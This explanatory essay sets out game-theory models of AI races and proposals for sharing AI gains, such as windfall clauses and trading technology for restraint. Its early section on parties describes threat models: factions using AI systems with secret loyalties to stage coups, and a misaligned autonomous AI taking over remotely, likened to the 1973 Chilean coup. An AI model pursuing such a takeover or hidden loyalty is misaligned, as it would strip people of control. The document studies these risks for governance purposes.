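# Sharing the gains from AI so that no one is driven to seize power

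## Why actors race or seize power, and what sharing could change

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give whoever builds or controls the most capable systems a very large share of the world's income and much of its military strength. Companies and governments that expect this have a reason to get those systems first, even if hurrying means taking less care over safety. Some people may also see a chance to use the systems to take control of everyone else. One family of proposals would weaken both motives by dividing the gains beforehand, so that every party can count on a good share whoever comes out ahead. The proposals include pledges of future profits, access to technology in exchange for restraint, public ownership of AI companies and even a stake for AI systems themselves. They all assume that a party sure of a good share will not risk disaster to try to take everything.

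The prize could be so large because AI could turn a small early lead into most of the world economy. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country one year ahead of another stays ahead by the same ratio. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how that ratio widens over time if AI makes the growth rate itself rise, even when both countries follow the same path. At the extreme, nearly all power could end up with one country, one company or one person.

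In late 2026 the money and the rivalry in AI are already large. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, raised about $81 billion in a November share offering that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. The same week, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose any global attempt to "control or stifle" the technology, whereas President Xi had said in July that AI should not be one country's "solo performance", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the US Treasury Secretary said this would not affect the competition between them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,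 Bessent says*.

### The parties, and two different acts

The obvious actors are states, which compete for security and rank as well as wealth, and companies, which compete for customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, points out that companies may also acquire abilities that used to belong to governments, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that governments face. In one of its scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system and begin to use it for their own ends.

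That scenario involves a faction, a group inside a company or a state. Factions matter because AI could replace the many people a coup used to need, any of whom could refuse to take part. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. They could have an AI workforce loyal to them alone, systems with secret loyalties, or sole access to key capabilities. A bargain between two governments gives such a group nothing unless the bargain includes it.

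AI systems themselves may also try to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the military overthrew an elected president who could do little once it had turned against him. An autonomous AI system whose goals differ from those of its developers could conceivably organise a similar coup remotely, with few warning signs. The comparison illustrates how a takeover might happen but includes no estimate of how likely it is.

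Racing means trying to reach a decisive AI capability before anyone else, sacrificing safety for speed. Seizing power means using a capability to take control of others against their will. An actor can do one without the other. A company may race only to win customers, and a general may seize power with a system that somebody else built. The two are still connected, because the winner of a race may gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that its holder could break any agreement without facing consequences. Parties that fear this outcome have a reason to race in self-defence.

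### Why a race can trap the people in it

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides terms for describing this problem. A payoff is the value a party places on an outcome. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which two AI laboratories may face if each can race or hold back. The numbers below are invented.

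| Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs to A and B | Payoffs if a lone racer hands over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| races | holds back | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| holds back | races | 0 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| races | races | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Without sharing, if lab B holds back, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B, so they get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held back. Sharing could change this through a side payment, which is a payment from one party to another that changes what each gains by its choice. If a lab that races alone must give half of its winnings to the other lab, A does better by holding back whether B holds back (3 against 2) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so neither lab races.

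Researchers disagree about whether the real contest has this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and the loss from a catastrophe can be larger than the gain from victory. Both states pause if they think the loss enormous, and both race if they think it small beside the advantage of winning. For some values in between, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, so a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust. In other cases the leader pauses and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

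A joint pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller, and promising the loser a share is one way to shrink that advantage. If only the laggard wants to race, the payment should go to the laggard. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper concedes that the room for a pause seems limited for now.

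Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that fear of disaster can help restrain firms without any payment. In their model, two firms care only about profit, see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed pace, and once the more advanced firm's progress exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. The reverse is true when the danger is high, and either can happen in between. Sharing can therefore help most where the danger is, or seems, too low to restrain the firms by itself. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

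For the size of the effect there is a working paper of November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Speed brings profits sooner and improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated risk by at least

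N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much value a profit loses by coming a month later), κ is the strength with which a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures the threshold is about 8.3% a month. The contest for the prize, the term with κ, supplies 7.5 of that. The rest comes from impatience and from the fact that each lab counts only its own part of the danger it creates. Labs that set a common speed would accept the delay at 0.25%. A fourth lab raises the threshold to 10.6%.

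In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12% when the prize no longer depends on speed, compared with 6% under the common speed. Each lab would have the same expected payoff if the labs agreed beforehand to a guaranteed equal split of the prize, so this fall is a fair measure of what perfect sharing could do in the model. Pooling only half of the prize would halve the contest term. The probability of catastrophe is 49% when the contest is half as decisive, so half the sharing achieves less than half the improvement.

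These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then fits κ to match, so much of the contest's importance in the result follows from that assumption. The contest's share also depends on the order of the calculation. It accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common speed if it is removed first, but 39% if it is removed second.

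### The seizure condition

The same reasoning fits any party and either act. A party will race or seize power when it expects more from doing so than from its promised share, that is, when

p × V + (1 − p) × L − c > t × S

Here p is the party's estimate of its chance of success, V is the value of having everything, L is the value of losing, c is the cost of the attempt, S is the value of the promised share, and t is the probability the party assigns to receiving that share. A share that never arrives counts as zero, whether the winner refuses to pay or somebody else seizes everything first.

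Suppose two parties each value the whole prize at 100 and losing at 0, and each thinks it has a 0.4 chance of seizing the prize if it tries. Trying reduces the payoff by 5, win or lose. Suppose also that value is linear, so half the prize is worth half as much as the whole. Trying to seize the prize is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, and a party that fully trusts the promise to share will keep to the deal for a share of 35 or more. The two parties together need 70, so a deal is possible with 30 left over.

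Distrust can destroy the deal. If each of the two sees only a 50% chance of being paid, each needs a promise of 70, and together they need 140, more than the 100 available. The deal survives here only if each thinks the chance of being paid is at least 70%. A larger prize does not help, because the temptation to seize power grows along with the share.

Optimism has a similar effect. If two parties each put their chance of winning at 0.6, each values seizing power at 55, so they need 110 between them to accept a deal. They cannot both be right in an open contest with one winner, so better information about their relative strength might make a deal possible where a more generous offer could not.

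The number of parties also matters. Three parties that each believe they have a 0.4 chance of winning need 105 in total, so no division of the 100 will satisfy them all. In an open contest, they are too optimistic, since their chances add up to more than 1. If each correctly put its chance at a third, they would need a little over 28 apiece, or 85 in all, and the deal would hold. But p may instead be a party's chance of winning if it strikes by surprise while the others are keeping their word. Those chances can add up to more than 1 because they belong to different possible events, and all three parties could be right about them. Each additional party then needs a share of the same 100 large enough to keep it from striking.

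Finally, sharing can fail if the parties want something that cannot be split. Suppose sole command accounts for 70 of the 100 at stake, and money and goods for only 30. A party without command can get at most 30, which is less than the 35 that seizing power is worth, and if nobody holds command, there is only 30 to share among them all. A ruler who wants to be first, or an AI system whose goal leaves no room for anyone else's, would be in this position.

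Sharing changes only the right-hand side of the inequality. Inspections and penalties lower the left-hand side, the value of seizing power. If they raise the cost of an attempt from 5 to 20, each party needs only 20 to hold back, so the three who could not agree before now need 60 in total. Fear of disaster also lowers the left-hand side. If a failed attempt ends in a catastrophe worth −100, seizing power is worth 40 − 60 − 5 = −25, and parties who believe in the danger hold back without any payment.

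### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

The kind of thing a party receives matters as much as the amount. Benefit-sharing means giving others money, goods or access derived from AI without much changing who holds power. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists three forms: sharing resources such as computing power or data, widening access to AI systems, and passing on part of the proceeds. Some advocates want this to help poorer countries develop, but a powerful state may also favour it to advance its own economic and security interests. Power-sharing means giving others capabilities or control rights that change the balance between giver and receiver. Examples are the weights of a leading AI model (the file of numbers that lets its holder run the model without the developer), offensive weapons, or a veto over how the developer uses its systems.

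The line between benefits and power is blurred. A seat on an advisory board is a benefit, but adding a veto turns it into power. Money is the standard benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can never take back lets the receiver buy power. Access to AI over the internet is a benefit as long as the developer can monitor it and cut it off.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes an early argument for power-sharing. If only one party can control a powerful system, others have to race to have any say in its first use. Engineers could ease that pressure by building systems that several parties can steer together, such as systems that take in the beliefs and values of many users. The paper also warns that companies that share control could collude against the public.

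In the seizure condition, benefit-sharing raises S, while power-sharing also changes p. If a leader has a 0.7 chance of seizing everything and a laggard has a 0.1 chance, with the other numbers as before, the leader needs at least 65 to keep to a deal and the laggard needs only 5. If the leader hands over enough capability to make the chances 0.5 and 0.3, the minimum shares become 45 and 25. Because the laggard can then insist on five times as much, a leader will prefer to give money rather than capability. For the same reason, a laggard has an incentive to build up its AI programme before bargaining starts.

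An actor that is behind in the race has good reason to prefer power to payments. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing the most advanced systems altogether. China would be giving up its own programme for payments from a rival that might soon be strong enough to end them without consequences (the commitment problem). If China had the capability itself, it would still have it after the payments ended.

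## Pledging the winnings before the race is decided

A pledge to give away part of a fortune costs a company least when it has little idea whether it will ever earn one. This is the reasoning behind the windfall clause, a pledge AI companies would make in advance to give away a set part of any extremely large profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to *windfall clause*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) then set out what a company might sign. The plan is a form of benefit-sharing because it would share money but leave control of the technology where it is.

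### The terms of the pledge

The signatory would normally be a private company that builds or uses advanced AI. It would sign a binding contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. What the company owed each year would depend on its profit before income tax, measured as a share of the world's total economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this to a fixed sum in dollars because a profit that looks like a windfall today could be ordinary in a much larger economy. They suggest 1% of world output as the point where a windfall begins, and they offer these rates as an illustration:

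| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. A company with a profit of 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of that profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, and the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm that had reached the second band. The 1% rate in that band is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is intended to let the distributor practice while the sums are small, and to make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

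O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipients largely open. The money should benefit humanity broadly, and it could go first to people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. The distributor should spend it effectively, answer for its decisions and give the public some voice, perhaps by letting people elect some of the decision-makers. The companies might also have some influence, because they might not sign without it. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle whether each country or each person should get an equal share, or whether poorer countries should come first.

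Rival AI companies are not among the intended recipients, so a company that loses the race would gain from the clause only to the extent that it values what the distributor does with the money.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to win goodwill from customers and hire researchers more easily, because many researchers prefer responsible employers. They cite a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A government might also be less likely to tax a signatory heavily or seize it. A mining company in the Belgian Congo had a similar motive in 1946. It had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and, fearing criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because he did not want to draw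 attention to the size of the profits.

Signing could cost a company little. In one example, a company in 2019 estimates a 1% chance that it will earn $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would then owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments at 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

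The promise is cheap here only because the payments are unlikely and far away. If the chance is 10% and the payments start after ten years, the same method gives an expected cost of about $170 billion. A higher expected cost also weakens the legal case for the clause. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, expect gifts to charity to be reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the pledge by its expected cost on the day of signing, much as it would judge share options that later turn out to be worth billions. That argument works much better for a company with a remote chance of a windfall than for one that expects it soon.

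They acknowledge that the companies most willing to sign should therefore be least likely to have to pay. They also worry that investors would prefer a rival that has not signed, which could help less generous companies win. In response, they tentatively suggest paying the distributor in company shares and letting the company raise new money by issuing other shares with a stronger claim on its profits. To make evasion harder, the clause would cover subsidiaries and count the proceeds if a company sold its AI business to an outsider.

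### A race in which safety costs speed

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality and keep society stable. An earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), adds that payments across borders could make countries less hostile as they compete for the benefits of AI. Neither paper works out how a pledge would change a race. That requires a model of the race, and the usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

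In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

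A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the team in second place can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety is s and its lead in capability is D, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − D to win. Winning would then be worth about s − D to the laggard, whereas staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard stays behind as long as s is no more than D / e. In equilibrium, therefore,

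winner's safety = D / e, or 1 if D / e is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

The risk of disaster, averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, is about 23% for two firms with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. In 56% of cases the lead is at least 0.5 and the winner takes full precautions, so all the danger comes from closer races. Before the firms know their capabilities, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of about 0.58.

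This race is safer when the firms know less about capabilities. If each firm knows only its own capability, the risk is about 19%, and if neither knows even that, the risk is zero. When a firm doesn't know how close its rival is, it gains little, on average, from cutting safety by a given amount. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, but that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

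### Adding the pledge to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to this model, under which the winner gives away a share t of the prize. (In the seizure condition, t stood for the chance of being paid.) The donation enmity, d, measures how much the firms dislike seeing the money go to good causes, on the same scale as e. At d = 0 a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at d = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it.

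A winner that avoids disaster now gets 1 − td. A loser gets (1 − t)(1 − e) from the part that its rival keeps and t(1 − d) from the part that goes to good causes. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − t) × e. What matters for safety is the size of this gap compared with the payoff from winning, so the firms behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − t) / (1 − td)

Every payoff is also multiplied by 1 − td, which is the price the firms pay for greater safety.

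Suppose the two firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2. A safe victory is now worth 0.9 and a rival's safe victory 0.65, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The table shows the averages for this and other pledges:

| Share pledged (t) | Donation enmity (d) | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
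| none | – | 23% | 0.578 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 21% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 15% | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.500 |

If the firms pledge everything, winning and losing are worth the same, so neither firm has a reason to cut safety, and each is certain to get 1 − d. Without a pledge, each expects 0.578, so a full pledge leaves them better off only if d is below about 0.42. When d is 0.4, pledging half leaves the firms slightly worse off than pledging nothing, but pledging everything leaves them better off because only a full pledge removes the danger completely.

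Bova and colleagues consider donation enmities in this range plausible. Yet a d of 0.42 means that a company values a dollar given to good causes as much as 58 cents kept. A company that cared only about its own profit would have a d of 1, and pledging any part of the prize short of all of it would leave the effective enmity at e. The race would be just as dangerous, and the winner would be poorer. Such companies would value a payment to the losing firms more, but it would leave less for everyone else.

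The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would also have only a small effect on this race. A company with a profit of 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of that profit, which would lower the risk from 23% to 21% if d is 0.2. A company with a profit of 10% of world output would give away 18% of it, and even one whose profit equalled world output would give away less than half. A clause meant to slow a race would need much higher rates than one that pays for retraining and relief.

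### Getting everyone to sign

A company that signs alone bears the cost, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer race. Bova and colleagues would solve this with an assurance contract, which binds nobody until everyone has signed. Each firm then chooses between everyone pledging and no one pledging, and it cannot benefit from the others' restraint by refusing, because its refusal cancels the deal. The clause takes effect only if somebody earns a windfall, so in the model it is worth signing however unlikely the firms think a windfall is.

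Signing becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. A full pledge benefits a firm if its donation enmity, d, is no higher than 1 minus the payoff it expects without a clause, and danger lowers that payoff. With five firms instead of two, the risk of disaster without a clause is 45% and each firm expects a payoff of only 0.33, so a full pledge benefits each firm for any d up to about 0.67. The firms would then sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than have it go to the distributor's causes.

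In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, great danger can restrain firms without any payment, because they can respond to each other during the race. Here each firm chooses once, and the danger comes from close competition, so fear of disaster restrains them less.

When the firms sign also matters. Bova and colleagues distinguish an early clause, which the firms sign before they know who is ahead, from a late clause, which they sign afterwards. For the leader with a lead of 0.2, safety and expected payoff are both 0.4 without a clause. If d is 0.2, a late clause that pledges 65% of the prize lets this leader take full precautions without being overtaken and raises its payoff to about 0.87. Bova and colleagues show that whenever the leader would otherwise run some risk of disaster, a late clause that benefits both firms exists for any d up to 0.5. They infer that firms would rarely want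 to leave an early clause once they learned their positions.

Their equations do not support this for the two-firm race above. In 56% of cases the leader would take full precautions anyway, so a pledge reduces its share of the prize without making it any safer. With an early clause where t = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the leader would be better off without the clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.45, or about 60% of the time. A leader might agree to some new clause without being willing to keep the old one.

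The early clause works like insurance. Before the firms know their positions, both gain by signing, because each might turn out to be the laggard. Afterwards, a firm with a long lead would prefer to withdraw its pledge, while the laggard wants to keep the clause because it raises the payoff from a safe loss from 0.5 to 0.65. An early clause therefore has to bind the leader against its will in many of these races. A later section discusses whether anyone could make a winner pay.

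### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculations so far assume that the winner honours its pledge. If the firms instead see only an even chance that a court could enforce it, a pledge of half the prize has the effect of a pledge of a quarter. With d at 0.2, the risk of disaster then falls to about 18% instead of 13%. Doubt about payment therefore makes the race more dangerous from the start, before there are any winnings to share.

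The model also assumes that the firms can give away any part of the prize. If only 30% of the prize were money and the rest were power over others, the risk would be about 17% even if the firms pledged all the money.

Getting every rival to sign is harder in practice than in the model. An assurance contract gives each firm a veto, and a firm with a long lead may want to use it. A new competitor might also appear after the others have signed, or a government might run its own project. If the contract bound only its signers, an outsider could keep everything when it won and still benefit from the others' donations when it lost.

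The model assumes that a disaster hits everyone equally, which makes the clause look more useful. Each firm has reason to give up some of its winnings to make its rival more cautious, because the rival's mistake would ruin it too. If a failed system mainly hurt the company that built it, the others would gain less from the clause. The model also leaves out enmities above 1, at which a party would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. It doesn't count harm to the public either, so a pledge that doesn't benefit the firms could still be worthwhile for everyone else.

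### Rewards and penalties in a longer race

Each firm in these models chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real companies can respond when a rival becomes less careful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race between two developers who choose in each of many rounds whether to take precautions. A careful developer bears a cost and moves at normal speed, while a careless one moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a careless winner may lose everything in a disaster that leaves its rival unharmed.

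In the model, developers belong to a larger population, and each tends to copy others who are doing better than itself. If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the population does better with precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%. But carelessness spreads whenever the risk is below 78%, so between these two figures developers drift into a race that leaves them all worse off. Having some developers start carefully and then copy their rival's last move does not help, although this strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games.

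Han and colleagues then let careful developers give up some of their own speed to punish or reward rivals. A careful developer can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also reward a careful rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, penalties reduce carelessness, even if punishing a rival slows the punisher just as much. When the risk is below 33%, fast development is better for the whole population, but penalties that slow the punisher little and the rival a lot can make developers too cautious. Rewards do not backfire like this, but they help only if they speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. Careful developers who give no rewards always do better than those who give them, so givers remain rare. Han and colleagues suggest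 rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

The rewards in this model are closer to power-sharing than to a windfall pledge, because they make a rival faster during the race. The model doesn't include a promise to divide the prize, so it cannot show how a windfall clause would fare over many rounds. It does show that careful developers may stop giving voluntary rewards if others can benefit without contributing. An assurance contract addresses that problem at signing, but someone must still enforce it in later rounds.

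### Pledges by late 2026

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause as of late 2026. Anthropic's co-founders made a similar but personal promise in January 2026, when they pledged to give 80% of their wealth to philanthropy. Employees also committed company shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026).

Such a pledge could give away a lot of money, but it covers the wealth of particular people and not the company's profits, so other shareholders still gain in full if Anthropic wins. It may also do little to calm a race if the donors choose the causes themselves. Suppose the heads of two companies each promise to give away everything. Each values their own giving as much as keeping the money, but the other's giving only half as much. Winning is then worth 1 and losing 0.5, the same as in the race without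 a pledge. A common fund would remove that difference, because the money would go to the same causes whoever won.

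## Trading technology for restraint

Under a windfall clause, the winner of the AI race gives money to good causes. A leader could instead share some of its knowledge about AI with a laggard during the race, and in return the laggard would stop trying to build the decisive technology itself. This is a form of power-sharing, because the knowledge would make the laggard a stronger competitor if it started racing again. The idea is attractive for the same reason, since a leader that stopped sharing would face a serious rival and so has a reason to keep its word.

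Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, work out when such a trade could hold. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty while checking that they are not building weapons. The paper is a draft labelled "preliminary", and the research centre GovAI still dates it July 2022 in its publication list, *International institutions and agreements*.

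### The game and the bargain

In the model, two states compete over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader starts with at least one more than the laggard. In every period each state decides whether to do research, which has a fixed cost and some chance of producing one discovery. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states equally. Stafford and Trager define accidents broadly to include design flaws, criminals' misuse of a new system and changes that make war more likely.

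Discoveries bring benefits straight away. If both states know a discovery, each gets half of its value in every later period, and if only one state knows it, that state gets all of it. One discovery will turn out to be the decisive technology, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, but nobody knows how far away it is. Each time a state goes beyond what anyone knew before, there is the same small chance that it has reached the decisive technology. The contest then ends, and in every later period the winner receives a reward and the loser suffers a loss.

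At the end of each period, the leader can share as many of its extra discoveries as it likes. The laggard can use them without risking an accident because the leader has already tried them out.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the decisive discovery to itself. If either side breaks a rule, both return to racing permanently, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. If each side prefers the deal to the race, the deal is self-enforcing and needs no court or outside power to uphold it.

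The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one state is testing anything new. But the laggard gives up all hope of winning, and the deal promises it nothing after the leader wins. The two sides share only the benefits of discoveries made before then.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

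In Stafford and Trager's main example, a deal can fail because the laggard is either too close or too far behind. The two sides can agree only if the gap is exactly 2 discoveries. The laggard prefers to race at a gap of 1, and the leader prefers to stop sharing at a gap of 3 or more.

In this example, research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery 40% of the time. Each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the decisive one, so under the deal the contest lasts 25 periods on average. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner of the contest gets 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state that does research causes an expected 0.25 of accident damage per period to itself and the same to its rival, and both states value a payoff 5% less for each period they have to wait. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following payoffs, counted from the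 moment of decision:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: keeps the deal | Laggard: races | Leader: shares a discovery | Leader: withholds it and races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has about a one in three chance of winning, so it won't give up the race in exchange for the leader's older discoveries. At a gap of two, its chance is lower and it prefers the deal, although it expects to lose either way. The leader, by contrast, fears a race less the further ahead it is, and at a gap of three it would rather keep its latest advantage.

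The leader's margin at a gap of 2 is thin, 37.2 against 36.3. If an ordinary discovery were worth 1.1 per period instead of 0.9, the leader would also withhold at that gap, and no deal would be possible at any gap.

Whether the leader trades technology for restraint therefore depends heavily on the value of ordinary discoveries. When that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even if the leader gives it nothing. When it is somewhat higher, a distant laggard would keep researching, but if accidents are harmful enough, the leader will keep sharing to prevent them however far ahead it is. At higher values, a deal is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is decisive, and high stakes. When discoveries are even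 more valuable, no deal is possible at any gap. Stafford and Trager established the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly by computation, so those conditions are less certain than if they had been fully proved.

Economists have studied a commercial version of this trade. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, considers a company that licenses its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor will not develop its own. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, find that the gap between two companies matters here as well, because licensing discourages research when one company's production costs are much lower than the other's but encourages it when their costs are close.

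### Why higher stakes can help

If the harm from losing the contest is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard in the example accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader refuses at every gap. Sharing is still worth 37.2 to the leader, because the deal guarantees that it wins and so the harm from losing doesn't affect its payoff. Withholding at a gap of 1 is now worth 38.4, up from 33.9, because the leader has much less to fear from losing the race that follows, and therefore too little reason to share.

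Higher stakes help only at some gaps, however. If losing carries a penalty of 10 per period, the same calculation gives a deal at gaps of 3 and 4 but no longer at 2, where the laggard would now rather fight for its 24% chance. Raising the stakes makes the leader more willing to make a deal and the laggard less willing, so the gaps at which a deal works become larger.

Adding a pledge of the winnings to the trade can help close rivals reach a deal, but it can ruin the trade between rivals that are further apart. Suppose the winner in the original example promised to pay its whole reward of 1 per period to the loser, and everyone believed it. A deal would become possible at a gap of 1, because the laggard would mind losing less. But at a gap of 2, where the trade worked before, the leader would stop sharing its technology.

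### How cash payments unravel

The leader could keep all its knowledge and pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment at the start is no use without a court to enforce the contract, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. With regular payments, the leader can stop paying if the laggard cheats. But the leader continues to make discoveries while the laggard does not, so the gap between them grows.

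If a laggard would give up racing without payment once it was 5 discoveries behind, the leader would have no reason to pay at that gap, and both sides know it. At a gap of 4, the laggard can see that the leader's next discovery will end the payments. If that discovery is likely to come soon, the laggard does better to start racing now, while it still has some chance. The leader can foresee this, so it won't pay at a gap of 4 either. That gives the laggard a reason to race at a gap of 3, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, back to the first day. No deal is signed, even though both sides would have preferred a lasting one. This is an example of the commitment problem, which a later section covers in general terms.

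Giving the laggard knowledge instead of cash avoids this because the gap doesn't grow. After the leader has made twenty more discoveries, a laggard that started two discoveries behind is still two behind, and its threat to race is as strong as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive technology is still a long way off.

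The pace of discovery matters because it determines how many payments the laggard can expect before they stop. If the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods, the next one is 2.5 periods away on average. If it makes one in 2% of periods, the average wait is 50 periods, and a laggard might be content to accept payments for that long even if it knew they would then stop.

### When only cash works

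Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the leader can secure restraint by paying cash but not by sharing knowledge. Their own example seems to include such cases. If a leader at least 3 discoveries ahead pays the laggard 3 per period as long as the laggard does no research, the laggard's payoff is about −4.7, compared with −8.2 or less if it races. The leader gets about 39, compared with at most about 30 in a race, so it would lose more by ending the deal than it would save by withholding one payment of 3.

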